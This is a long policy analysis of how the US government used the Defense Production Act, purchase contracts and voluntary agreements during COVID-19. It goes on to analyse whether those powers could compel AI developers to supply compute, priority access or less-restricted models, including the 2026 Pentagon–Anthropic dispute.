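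These figures are rough because the government kept no proper tally. GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Increase Transparency and Identify Future Actions* (2020) found that only four of the first 25 rated contracts for medical supplies had their rating recorded in the federal procurement database, which had no field for ratings. GAO identified the rest from announcements and contract files, and left out four actions for which the health department had supplied no documents.

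### Ventilators

On 27 March 2020, President Trump told the health secretary to use the Defense Production Act to make General Motors "accept, perform, and prioritize" contracts for ventilators. The *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding General Motors Company* let the secretary decide how many. On paper, the order went beyond prioritizing contracts to directing production, since it told a car company to make medical equipment. The rules on priority-rated orders normally let a company refuse to supply something it does not sell, so General Motors might have had legal grounds to refuse.

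But General Motors was willing, and had spent more than a week working with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle, to convert a car-electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. On the day of the order it said it could build 10,000 machines a month from April. Trump (2020), in *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production*, called the negotiations productive but complained that "GM was wasting time". Krisher (2020), in *Trump issues order in effort to force General Motors to produce ventilators*, reported that the order seemed to be aimed at the price and the number of machines. Ventec's chief strategy officer said that his company, not General Motors, was negotiating with the government, and that FEMA had asked for several estimates that week without settling on a quantity. If he was right, the government had caused at least part of the delay.

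On 8 April the health department announced a rated contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million. Michigan Public (2020) noted that General Motors had said it would build them with or without an order. The price was about $16,300 a machine, slightly less than the roughly $18,000 Ventec had quoted in March. The president's pressure may have won that discount, but a buyer of 30,000 machines could expect one anyway. General Motors (2020) announced that it had delivered the last of them on 31 August, completing the contract in 154 days. It then handed control of the plant to Ventec.

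Trump urged Ford on Twitter to start making ventilators but did not give it an order like the one to General Motors. Ford built 50,000 ventilators with General Electric under a rated contract worth $336 million. Medical Xpress' *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020) reported on 2 September that both carmakers had finished. Ford's plant went back to making car parts. General Motors, which was under a presidential order, was not obviously faster than Ford, though the comparison is loose because the two companies built different ventilators.

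### Moving up the suppliers' queue

Priority over other customers for parts was probably the most useful thing the DPA gave both carmakers. A second presidential order, on 2 April 2020, named six companies already in the ventilator business: General Electric, Hill-Rom, Medtronic, ResMed, Philips and Vyaire. According to the National Governors Association's *Executive Orders Pertaining to the Defense Production Act* (2020), its explicit purpose was to "facilitate the supply of materials" to these companies. They received rated contracts within two weeks. An order of this kind benefits the company it names and burdens its suppliers, which must serve it first, and their other customers, who must wait.

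In all, the health department placed priority ratings on nine contracts for about 181,000 ventilators, at an initial cost of $2.3 billion. It later cut two of the contracts because demand had fallen. An official told GAO that most of the ventilators had arrived by the end of September 2020.

Most of the companies GAO interviewed said that ratings had helped them get materials. One needed meltblown fabric, the filter material in N95 respirators, after demand for it had jumped. The company used its rating to place priority orders with its supplier and meet its delivery date.

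A priority rating gives less advantage when many companies have one. In spring 2020, more than ten companies with ratings were trying to buy meltblown fabric at the same time, for masks and ventilators, and health officials had to help them find other suppliers and other ways to make it. A rating can also take supplies from buyers whose need is just as serious. One vaccine maker warned GAO that ratings could leave too few materials for other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Officials also worried that giving hospitals priority for liquid oxygen would leave water-treatment plants and rocket launch sites short.

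### 3M and the masks it exported

3M came closest to being an unwilling manufacturer. On 2 April 2020 Trump authorised FEMA to acquire as many N95 respirators from the company as FEMA's administrator thought appropriate. 3M (2020) replied the next day that it would gladly put FEMA's orders first, but it objected to the administration's separate request to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M argued that health workers there depended on them, and that other countries would retaliate by keeping their own masks at home, which could leave the United States with fewer. IndustryWeek's *3M Resists White House Request to Stop Mask Exports* noted that the president's order did not include this request.

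3M's exports were small, at about 6 million respirators a month before the pandemic, according to its letter to customers. It had since raised its American output from 22 million a month to 35 million and kept the whole increase in the country. The company still came under intense pressure from Trump, who had said that it would "have a big price to pay". On 3 April he told FEMA to keep scarce protective equipment for domestic use.

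Under a settlement reached on 6 April, 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its factory in China, and the administration accepted that 3M's exports would continue (3M, 2020). If those exports were still running at 6 million a month, the government gave up a claim to about 18 million masks over that period and got a promise of nine times as many. Trump called the deal "very amicable" (Newmarker, 2020, *3M agrees with Trump to import an additional 166.5m respirators into U.S*). The threat does not account for all of the imports, because 3M had obtained China's approval to ship 10 million respirators to the United States before the settlement, though it had sought them at the administration's request.

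The formal order therefore covered only how much priority 3M gave the government's orders, which 3M had accepted at once. The company won the argument about exports and also received a large amount of federal business. FEMA placed six orders with it between April and August, worth about $104 million in total, and an official told GAO that 166.5 million respirators had arrived by 10 September. The government also agreed to pay 3M up to $202 million to expand its production.

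### Export limits and hoarding

FEMA used the stronger power of allocation on exporters as a group. Its rule of 10 April 2020 barred the export of certain masks, respirators and gloves without the agency's approval. FEMA could allow a shipment to leave, return it to the domestic market or buy it with a rated order. This was compulsion, because an exporter could lose a sale even after signing a contract with a foreign buyer.

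Even so, the rule spared most established manufacturers. It exempted those that had supplied foreign customers since before the pandemic, if they had sold at least 80% of their US output of the item in the United States. FEMA soon added other exemptions, including one for shipments to Canada and Mexico. The burden therefore fell mainly on brokers and new exporters. FEMA had written the rule to last four months, but renewed it in August and again in December, keeping the limits in force until the end of June 2021. It had reason to renew them, because in September 2020 it still had unfilled requests from states and other local authorities for 2.7 million medical N95 respirators and 149 million nitrile gloves.

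The government was harshest with hoarders. An executive order in March 2020 let the health department list scarce supplies. Once a supply was listed, stockpiling it beyond reasonable needs or reselling it above the market price was a crime. The Justice Department set up a task force and charged several people. In one case it seized more than 100,000 face masks, 10,000 surgical gowns and 500,000 pairs of gloves. These owners could not negotiate a contract or refuse to give up the goods, but they were individuals, not large manufacturers.

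### Meat plants

By late April 2020, outbreaks among workers had shut many slaughterhouses, and the big processors were warning of shortages. On 28 April, Trump found that meat and poultry were scarce and essential to national defence, and gave the Agriculture Secretary DPA powers over the companies that process them. The order did not require any plant to do anything, although many news reports described it as an order to stay open. The Agriculture Department urged companies and governors to reopen closed plants, but it never issued a formal DPA order to a processor. By mid-June, the industry's output was nearly back to normal.

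The processors were more than willing. Their trade association had sent officials a draft of such an order about a week earlier. They wanted support against state and county health officials who were closing plants, and some protection from lawsuits. If the order compelled anyone, it was those officials and the workers who were afraid of catching the virus.

Workers and the families of workers who had died later sued Tyson Foods, which argued that it had kept its plants open under federal direction. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a federal appeals court disagreed. It found that the government had at most strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open and had never told it that it must. If a company relies on official pressure without a formal order, courts may therefore treat the decision as the company's own.

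### Money for factories

GAO reports that between March 2020 and September 2021, the Pentagon invested about $3.1 billion in 60 projects to expand American production of medical supplies. Only six of these, worth about $200 million, used the financing powers in Title III of the DPA. The other 54 used ordinary contracting and money from other sources. Of the $3.1 billion, $1.8 billion went to tests and testing materials and almost $1 billion to protective equipment.

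The CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, gave the Pentagon $1 billion for DPA purchases in response to the virus, but the department used most of it for other purposes. The department put $687 million into relief for struggling defence suppliers, such as aircraft, shipbuilding and microelectronics firms, and another $100 million into a loan programme.

Companies that took government money for factories did so voluntarily and submitted their own proposals. Their contracts shaped what they built, so the government gained some influence over production by paying for it. Monthly American output of N95 respirators rose from about 46 million in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021, partly through the companies' own investment. GAO interviewed six recipients, too few to generalise from. Five said the money let them expand faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have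 expanded at all without it. The projects also ran longer than any of the orders. The Pentagon expected the last projects, which included new glove factories, to finish by September 2024.

None of these actions transferred a manufacturer to state ownership. The closest case was outside the DPA, in July 2020, when the Treasury took a minority stake of just under 30% in the trucking company YRC Worldwide in return for a $700 million loan from a relief fund for businesses important to national security.

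### The agreement among competitors

The DPA's voluntary agreements let the government steer supplies without issuing orders. On 17 August 2020, with the Attorney General's approval, FEMA set one up for medical supplies. Manufacturers and distributors could join a committee with federal officials to work out how to divide scarce goods between public and private users. Members received limited antitrust protection for actions they took under the agreement. A senior FEMA official chaired the committee, made the decisions and could draw up plans of action.

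This was close to allocation by consent. Joining was voluntary, but companies that joined agreed to let an official chair their discussions about customers. It also came late, five months after the first shortages. A plan for protective equipment followed on 8 December and allowed agencies to collect companies' data to estimate demand and coordinate deliveries. Working groups on medical devices, test kits and drugs met in summer 2021 and found no need for further meetings. A group on medical gases focused on oxygen.

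FEMA intended the agreement to run until 2025. GAO says it produced contacts and a distribution plan, but gives no figure for supplies delivered. Its main value may be in the next pandemic, since officials said they now knew how to set up such an agreement faster.

### How much compulsion there was

On one reading of this record, compulsion was rare and the DPA mostly sped up purchasing. Cleary Gottlieb's *Use of Authorities Under the Defense Production Act in Response to COVID-19*, a law firm's 2020 advice to clients, concluded that the Act had worked much more through incentives than through compulsion. Officials told GAO that the White House wanted a "tailored approach" that would disturb private industry as little as possible. Critics at the time complained of too little compulsion. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress pressed the Trump administration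 to invoke the Act sooner, and Baker concluded that it "was never used to full effect". The ventilator contracts and the factory projects fit this reading.

The other reading is that companies acted mainly because the government might order them to. A company that expects an order will often agree beforehand, so a count of formal orders understates the government's control. Trump hinted at this on the day of the General Motors order, when he said that "maybe we won't even need the full activation". The 3M settlement is the best example, since the government got a large commitment to import masks that the order had not required. Biden's consultations with industry are a milder example, since Baker notes that he had prepared companies for the use of the Act before he took office.

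Which reading is right depends on what each company would have done without the DPA. General Motors would almost certainly have built ventilators, and so would the established makers, though perhaps more slowly because they lacked parts. The meat processors wanted to open anyway. 3M might have imported fewer masks, or imported them later. Some exporters would have sold abroad. The first reading therefore explains most of the large contracts, and the second explains 3M's case and perhaps some bargaining over price that outsiders never saw. Companies' own accounts cannot settle the question, because a company that gave in to a threat has good reason to say afterwards that it was glad to help.

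The government was badly prepared to compel companies, which may help explain, along with restraint, why it rarely did so. GAO found that only three of 20 contracting officers at the health department had worked with the DPA's priority powers, and FEMA's DPA office had four full-time staff. Participants in a 2019 pandemic simulation were unsure how the Act applied to shortages of medical supplies. The health department has since created a DPA office and FEMA has picked out extra staff for emergencies, so the next administration could find it easier to issue commands.

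The companies' willingness to cooperate also depended on what officials wanted. When the government wanted more of a product, it offered contracts, parts and new factories, and manufacturers generally agreed. It turned to real compulsion when it wanted to stop a profitable activity, such as selling masks abroad or hoarding them for resale. This pattern supports the expectation that the government would use contracts in the countermeasure case and commands in the AI-assisted attack case.

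## Operation Warp Speed and the pooling of computers for COVID-19 research

When the government wanted something that did not yet exist, it relied far more on paying companies than on ordering them to act. Operation Warp Speed financed and coordinated the development of COVID-19 vaccines by private companies. A looser partnership, the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, gave researchers free time on some of the world's fastest supercomputers. These are the closest precedents for a government that wants AI companies to help it fight a disease.

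*The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine* (Jacobs and Armstrong, 2020), an early report on Warp Speed, called it a "Manhattan Project-style effort". The comparison is misleading about control. The federal government owned the Manhattan Project's factories and bombs, but under Warp Speed it took no shares in the vaccine makers and did not run their laboratories.

### Paying for vaccines before anyone knew they worked

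The health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, with a goal of 300 million vaccine doses. A vaccine maker usually waits for each stage of testing to succeed before paying for the next, more expensive one. The programme let companies overlap the stages by moving much of the financial risk to the government.

Officials backed several vaccines at once in case some failed. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) lists three criteria for choosing them: promising early data, a good chance of starting the final large trial between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Officials also chose vaccines based on three different technologies, two of which no licensed vaccine had used before.

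| Company | Type of vaccine | Main federal awards in 2020 | Doses covered | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Messenger RNA | $1.95 billion, for purchase only | 100 million | December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | About $2.5 billion | 100 million | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | About $1.5 billion | 100 million | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | 300 million | None |
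| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | 100 million | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | 100 million | None |

These awards total nearly $11 billion, excluding later orders. GAO puts federal commitments to vaccines and their distribution at about $13 billion by the end of 2020. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, put the whole programme at $18 billion. Backing vaccines in parallel was expensive, since up to $3.3 billion of the early awards went to two vaccines that American regulators never authorised.

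The contracts committed the government to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Under most of them, the government also paid companies to start large-scale production during the trials, which meant the public would pay for unusable doses if a vaccine failed. By January 2021 five of the six makers were producing on a commercial scale, although only two had permission to supply the public. All the companies still gathered safety data from small groups of people before starting large trials, though some ran animal studies at the same time as human trials.

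The military contributed engineers, contracting staff and planners. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw building work at vaccine plants, and programme officials asked for 16 defence staff to do quality control at two sites until the operators could hire their own. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians who had to install equipment. DPA priority ratings helped the vaccine companies get scarce supplies. One plant was waiting four to twelve weeks for items that used to arrive within a week before the pandemic began. By December 2020, officials had given priority ratings to 18 of the companies' supply contracts. As with ventilators, the ratings compelled suppliers to fill these orders first, which could delay their other customers' orders.

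The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. Both vaccines were about 95% effective in their trials. Production was slower than officials had hoped. Jacobs and Armstrong had reported a goal of enough doses for most Americans by the end of 2020, but companies had released only 63.7 million by 31 January 2021. The country did not reach 300 million injections until June.

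### What the state controlled

The government had the most control over the doses. It owned those it had bought, decided how many each state received and required that the vaccine be free to the public. It had much less control over the companies, which designed the vaccines. Officials influenced the companies' scientific choices mainly by deciding whom to fund and by applying pressure. In September 2020, for example, Moderna slowed recruitment to its main trial to enrol more Black and Hispanic volunteers after federal officials urged it to.

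The companies also kept their patents. When the federal government funds research, it normally gets some rights over the resulting inventions, including the right to have them licensed to another manufacturer if the owner does not meet a public health need. But GAO found that officials had committed about $8.8 billion of the $13 billion through "other transaction agreements", contracts in which such terms are negotiable. Pfizer negotiated an agreement without the licensing right.

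The federal government influenced vaccine prices only while it was the customer. As the only American buyer, it paid $19.50 a dose in its first order from Pfizer and about $15 in its first purchase from Moderna, not counting the money it gave Moderna for development. When it stopped buying for the general public in 2023, both companies set list prices of roughly $120 to $130 a dose.

Pfizer kept the most independence. It declined development money, and its July 2020 contract obliged the government to pay only for doses delivered after authorisation. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he wanted to spare its scientists the bureaucracy that comes with public funds. BioNTech, the German firm that invented the vaccine, did accept up to €375 million from the German government. Pfizer was still the first to win American authorisation. A promised sale was enough for a large company with its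 own cash, but Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, relied heavily on federal money.

Pfizer's independence became inconvenient for the government in December 2020, when officials wanted more doses and the company had already promised much of its output to other countries. Even then the government bargained with Pfizer, which agreed to sell the United States another 100 million doses by the end of July 2021. Newspapers reported that, in return, the government would use the DPA to help the company get scarce supplies.

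### A deal between rivals and a failed factory

In early 2021 Johnson & Johnson was behind on production, while its rival Merck had just abandoned its own COVID-19 vaccines and had spare factory space. The Biden administration brokered a deal, announced on 2 March, in which Merck would convert two plants to help make the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and offered up to $269 million towards the conversion. Officials also prioritised supply contracts so that Merck could take part, according to CSET's summary of Baker's report on the DPA. In a comparable AI deal, one developer might lend its computers to a rival whose model was better at biology.

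The government's investment in Emergent BioSolutions was less successful. The health department had supported the company's Baltimore plant since 2012 to prepare it for a pandemic. In 2020 the department committed another $628 million to Emergent, mostly to reserve manufacturing capacity. The plant made vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. It became public in March 2021 that AstraZeneca's ingredients had contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses.

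The government then put Johnson & Johnson in charge of making its own vaccine at the plant and moved AstraZeneca's work elsewhere. Emergent halted production at the FDA's request, and the agency's inspectors found dirty conditions and poorly trained staff. The government and Emergent ended their contract in November 2021. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that quality failures at Emergent had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

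An official had warned in June 2020 that the plant would need close monitoring, but the government had few alternatives. It had reserved a building and equipment without making sure that the staff could make two vaccines side by side. A government that reserved a data centre for a pandemic could make the same mistake, since the machines would be of little use without engineers who knew how to run the models. Officials also changed who was in charge of production within days, which shows how much a paying customer can do without owning the plant.

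### Immunity from lawsuits

One of the vaccine makers' main worries was being sued, and money could not remove it. When hundreds of millions of people receive a new product, some will fall ill afterwards, whether or not the product is the cause, and the resulting lawsuits could cost more than the sales bring in. In March 2020 the health secretary issued a PREP Act declaration for COVID-19, which protected makers, distributors and vaccinators from such lawsuits.

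Under this protection, people can sue only over wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. They must bring the case in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Anyone else who suffers a serious injury can apply to a government compensation fund, usually with a one-year deadline, but the fund has paid very few COVID-19 claims. The immunity has outlasted the public health emergency because the health secretary extended the COVID-19 declaration in December 2024 to the end of 2029.

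The Act protects people involved with drugs, biological products, medical devices and some protective equipment, so a general-purpose AI model would not itself count as a countermeasure. But the Act's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who supplies or licenses a service or research tool used to design a countermeasure. An AI developer whose model helped to design a vaccine could therefore claim protection from lawsuits by people the vaccine had injured.

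That would give AI companies another reason to volunteer in the countermeasure case. The Act would not help in the AI-assisted attack case, because a pathogen is not a countermeasure. A developer facing ruinous claims over its model's role in an attack would need new protection from Congress, which could demand considerable control in return.

### Free time on supercomputers

In March 2020 several American agencies and companies were separately offering computers to scientists studying the virus. According to the trade publication DCD, the consortium that brought these efforts together began with a phone call to the White House science office from Dario Gil, then head of IBM's research division. Gil and Michael Kratsios, the White House official who took up the idea, both later held senior science posts in the second Trump administration. *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*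 (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes how the consortium worked. It was written by people who helped run the consortium, though it is fairly candid.

Gil made his proposal to Kratsios on 17 March, and President Trump announced the consortium five days later. The founding members included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and two universities. There was no time for formal contracts, so members agreed to a short statement of intent, in which they promised to provide machines and expertise free of charge, to take part at their own risk and not to restrict one another.

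Researchers applied through a website that the National Science Foundation already used to allocate time on its machines. Scientific reviewers judged each proposal on its likely benefit to the COVID-19 response, its technical feasibility, its need for a supercomputer, the team's experience and the amount of computing required. A second committee, made up of members providing machines, matched successful projects with suitable computers. The host then approved access, usually within a day or two. The first project started on 26 March, two days after the first application arrived.

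Within months the consortium had grown to 43 members, including institutions in Japan, South Korea and Europe. Its capacity rose from 300 to more than 600 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), and it included about 50,000 graphics chips. When capacity had reached 483 petaflops, the Department of Energy estimated that the same resources would have cost more than $1 billion commercially. By late 2021 reviewers had considered over 200 proposals, and the consortium had supported more than 115 projects.

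Some of these projects produced useful results. A team at the University of Tennessee searched for existing drugs that might stop the virus and found three that worked against it in the laboratory, two of which went into clinical trials. Duke University researchers modelled how patients with different lungs could share a ventilator, and used the results to apply for emergency authorisation. California's health department published a county-by-county forecast of hospital demand on its website.

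Brase and colleagues nevertheless call the near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects closest to patient care did worst, partly because researchers could not get patient data and had little contact with hospitals or emergency agencies. Without formal agreements, the consortium could also support only research that scientists could publish openly, which excluded much of the drug companies' private work. These obstacles had little to do with the number of machines, so an order for more computing time would not have removed them.

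The consortium took machines away from other work. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House plan for improving on the effort in future emergencies, acknowledges that the shift to COVID-19 research delayed other scientific projects. Companies could spare the machines fairly easily in 2020, but the same contribution would look small today. Even if every one of the consortium's graphics chips had been as good as an H100, together they would have equaled about a twelfth of the compute that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, was using at the end of 2025. A government that wanted a large share of a frontier developer's compute would be asking it to interrupt its main business, and the developer might well be less generous than companies were in 2020.

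### The unfinished computing reserve

The 2021 blueprint proposed a permanent reserve of computers, software, data and experts that the government could call on in a crisis. A small office would run it for about $2 million a year, hold at least one exercise annually and draft activation rules for a separate federal body to approve. A shared technical platform would cost another $2 million a year. The main expense would be spare capacity, which the blueprint estimated at about 20% more computing than agencies used in normal times. Providers could use the extra capacity for ordinary research between crises, but would have to hand over a much larger share of their machines during one.

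The blueprint's model was the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit aircraft to the military in exchange for peacetime government business. Joining is voluntary, but members must fly when the military activates the fleet. A computing reserve on this pattern would be more binding than the consortium but less coercive than a rated order, because companies would consent in advance and give up the right to refuse later. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of seven respondents to a government request for comments, said that providers should not be able to opt out when their machines matched an identified need, but the blueprint did not settle whether they could.

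By August 2024 the reserve was still not operating. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, invited 20 experts, mostly from government, to discuss how the reserve might respond to a gas leak and a volcanic eruption. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, found that the biggest obstacle was legal. Agencies thought they could solve the technical problems fairly quickly but might need months to get authority to share machines or data, even in an emergency. Participants listed the DPA among the powers that might help.

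The reserve has a pilot office with members from the Army, the Energy Department and the main science agencies. The latest activity listed on the web page of NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, is a workshop in March 2025. Ordinary research computing has made more progress. Government Executive (2026) reported in September that the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, was becoming permanent. The resource has no emergency role, but a future administration could build one on its existing agreements, much as the consortium built on the science foundation's website.

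The idea of a reserve also has support in the industry. In a 2026 letter, OpenAI urged the government to secure "strategic compute" before needing it, and compared this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI wanted to keep government defenders up to date with new AI capabilities, and it has a commercial interest in selling to them. Still, if the government had already bought computing capacity, it would have less need to take any in a pandemic.

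### A Warp Speed for AI

In the Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye called for a programme to build an AI system that could do ten years of AI research in one year. Laye thought a new Manhattan Project was unrealistic because the leading researchers work for private companies and the Trump administration did not want to run the industry. Under his plan, companies would keep building the models, while the government would define the goal, set the tests, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate compute and power, and protect developers from foreign spies. Laye was certain that the programme would succeed within a year, but gave little reason why.

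Others have used the comparison differently. According to *WaPo*, a hostile summary in The National Pulse, the Washington Post columnist Josh Tyrangiel wanted to "warp speed" government agencies by introducing AI throughout them. This would make the state a bigger customer for AI but would not necessarily give it any say over how AI is developed. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has published a call for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, in which the author wanted the government to stop "taking a backseat role". The choice of historical model is therefore some indication of how much control an author wants, although neither Laye nor Tyrangiel was writing about a pandemic.

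The vaguer the goal of an AI programme modelled on Warp Speed, the more the government would tend to direct what companies build. The vaccines Warp Speed bought were easy to define. The six companies all targeted the same protein on the surface of the virus, a trial could show whether a vaccine prevented disease, and a contract could specify 100 million doses. Some pandemic work in AI is nearly as easy to define, such as a million hours of machine time or a ranked list of drug candidates. The government could buy these as it bought from Pfizer, paying on delivery and leaving the method to the company. But if it wanted a model that was generally better at biology, no one could specify in advance exactly what the developer had to deliver. Officials would then have to trust the developer or place their own staff in the company to supervise the work.

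The FDA independently decided whether the vaccines were safe and effective enough to authorise, separately from the officials who had paid for them. In autumn 2020 it insisted on about two months of safety monitoring, although the White House objected to a standard that would rule out authorisation before the election. The FDA would also review a drug designed with the help of AI, but no equivalent body would review the AI model, because American testing of frontier models before release is voluntary. The agency paying for an AI programme would probably have to set the tests and decide whether the model had passed. This would give the agency more power over the developer and leave no outside body to check whether it was moving too fast.

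However, the government would have less leverage as a buyer of frontier AI than it had as a buyer of vaccines. It was practically the only American customer for COVID-19 vaccines, and its $18 billion mattered a great deal to a company like Moderna. Frontier developers have ample private funding and huge numbers of private customers, so a programme of Warp Speed's size would make the government one important customer among many. Most developers could, like Pfizer, take the order and decline the conditions. If a company did decline, officials might bring up the DPA, as they did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026.

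An AI-assisted attack could give the government market power it otherwise lacks. If officials barred public access to every model capable of helping to make a pathogen, but still wanted their own scientists to use those models to develop a treatment, the government would become the only lawful customer for the developers' best systems. Developers would lose the private sales that had allowed them to refuse the government's terms, and it would have at least as much bargaining power over them as it had over the vaccine makers.

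## Whether emergency powers reach compute, models and training

The Defense Production Act (DPA) reaches the computers and models that AI companies already sell, but it probably does not let the government redesign a model or take one away. The government's legal position weakens as its demands move further from a company's ordinary business. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the main question is whether officials want an existing product on new terms or a new product. He was writing about a military dispute, but a health department would use the same Act.

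A government fighting a pandemic might make any of seven demands, ranging from reports on safety tests to the surrender of a model's weights and a halt to training. The Biden administration made the lightest demand in 2023, and the Pentagon threatened a much heavier one in 2026.

### Reports on safety tests

Health officials might first ask what a developer's models can do with pathogens and what the developer's own tests have found. The power to collect information in section 705 of the DPA covers these questions. In his October 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning very capable general-purpose models that could threaten security. Companies had to report on their training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected the runs and the weights, and the results of red-teaming,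 in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

Biden's order did not name the section of the DPA it relied on. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) inferred from the order's wording and the Commerce Secretary's description of the programme as a survey that it relied on section 705. Commerce said in January 2024 that it had begun to require reports, but by July it had published no details of what it was asking for. It proposed a formal rule that September and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

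Critics argued that the DPA exists to promote production, not to restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments weak, because safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as machining its parts, and section 705 requires no emergency. They gave more weight to the fact that the reporting duty Biden imposed had no end date, whereas Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

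A pandemic would weaken that last objection, because officials could tie the reports to a particular outbreak. A developer would probably do better to argue about the size of the request than to refuse it. It would have a stronger case for refusing if officials wanted results from tests it had never run, since a power to collect information does not obviously include a power to order new experiments.

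### First place in the queue for a model

Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. A rated order could put the health department's requests ahead of everyone else's. Rozenshtein regards this power as well established because the government regularly uses ratings to buy software and IT services. The developer would have few grounds to object, and the DPA would protect it from claims by customers whose requests it delayed.

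However, the government would be buying the product in its existing form. The regulations let a company refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, and those terms include its usage policy. A government virologist with a rated order might therefore get faster answers while the model's safeguards still blocked questions about how a virus infects cells. Priority also adds little when the developer has spare computing capacity.

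### A share of a data centre

An agency that knows how much computing time it needs can place a rated order with a cloud company. If it does not yet know, it can use the allocation power to make the company set capacity aside. The company already rents out computing capacity, so it could hardly refuse on the grounds that the government wanted a new product. Its best defence would be that it had already committed the capacity to other rated orders, perhaps from the Pentagon.

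Officials have little experience with allocation orders. Bullock and colleagues state that no administration had used allocation since the end of the Cold War. This overlooks FEMA's 2020 allocation order limiting mask exports, though that order covered goods at the border, not services such as computing. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's remark that the allocation clause is the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The clause is worded so broadly that it seems easily to cover renting out part of a data centre.

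The effect on the developer depends on the size and length of the order. Suppose that a developer plans a training run that needs a cluster of 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. On the first day, the government takes 20% of the chips for 90 days:

20,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 43.2 million chip-hours

The developer continues on the other 80,000 chips and has finished 80% of the work when the order ends. The full cluster then finishes the rest in 18 days, so the run takes 108 days instead of 90. If the government renewed the order until the run was over, the run would take 112.5 days.

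At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the government would pay the cluster's owner about $86 million, a small fraction of the cost of Operation Warp Speed. A developer that was only renting the cluster would probably receive nothing for the delay, because courts have treated such losses as frustrated contracts rather than takings. The eighteen-day delay could seriously hurt a developer whose closest rival kept all its machines, though it may matter little to one with a long lead.

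The example assumes that the run slows in proportion to the chips it loses. But engineers carefully plan how to divide a large run among its chips, so losing a fifth of them could force a pause while they reorganise it. A developer with several clusters, however, could protect the run completely by moving less urgent work.

### A model without its usage limits

A developer can limit a model in three main ways, and the law may treat each differently. The developer can forbid certain uses by contract, block dangerous requests and answers with separate filters called classifiers, and train the model itself to refuse.

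The most evenly balanced question is whether the government can demand a model without the developer's contract restrictions. Rozenshtein expects the government to argue that a model with the same weights and abilities is the same product, whatever the contract allows. The developer would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. The rule about regular terms of sale helps the developer against a rated order, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The rule is less useful against an allocation order, because the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he or she thinks necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks this wording slightly favours the government, but agrees with Charlie Bullock, the lead author of the Institute for Law & AI memorandum, that neither side is certain to win.

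For classifiers, the question is instead whether the developer already supplies a version without them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was at first available only to selected partners working on cyber defence. A developer with a similar arrangement for biologists could hardly tell a health department that the less restricted model was a new product. It could object that the department did not meet its conditions for partners, but that would again be an argument about terms. A developer that had never offered such a version could more plausibly call it a new product.

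### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came closest to testing these arguments in February 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. The contract barred the Pentagon from using Anthropic's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had accepted those limits, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

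On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to use the DPA unless the company agreed to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Hegseth did not say publicly which part of the Act he meant. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, and that he wanted Claude without the contractual limits, although he might have gone further and demanded retraining. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI for classified work too.

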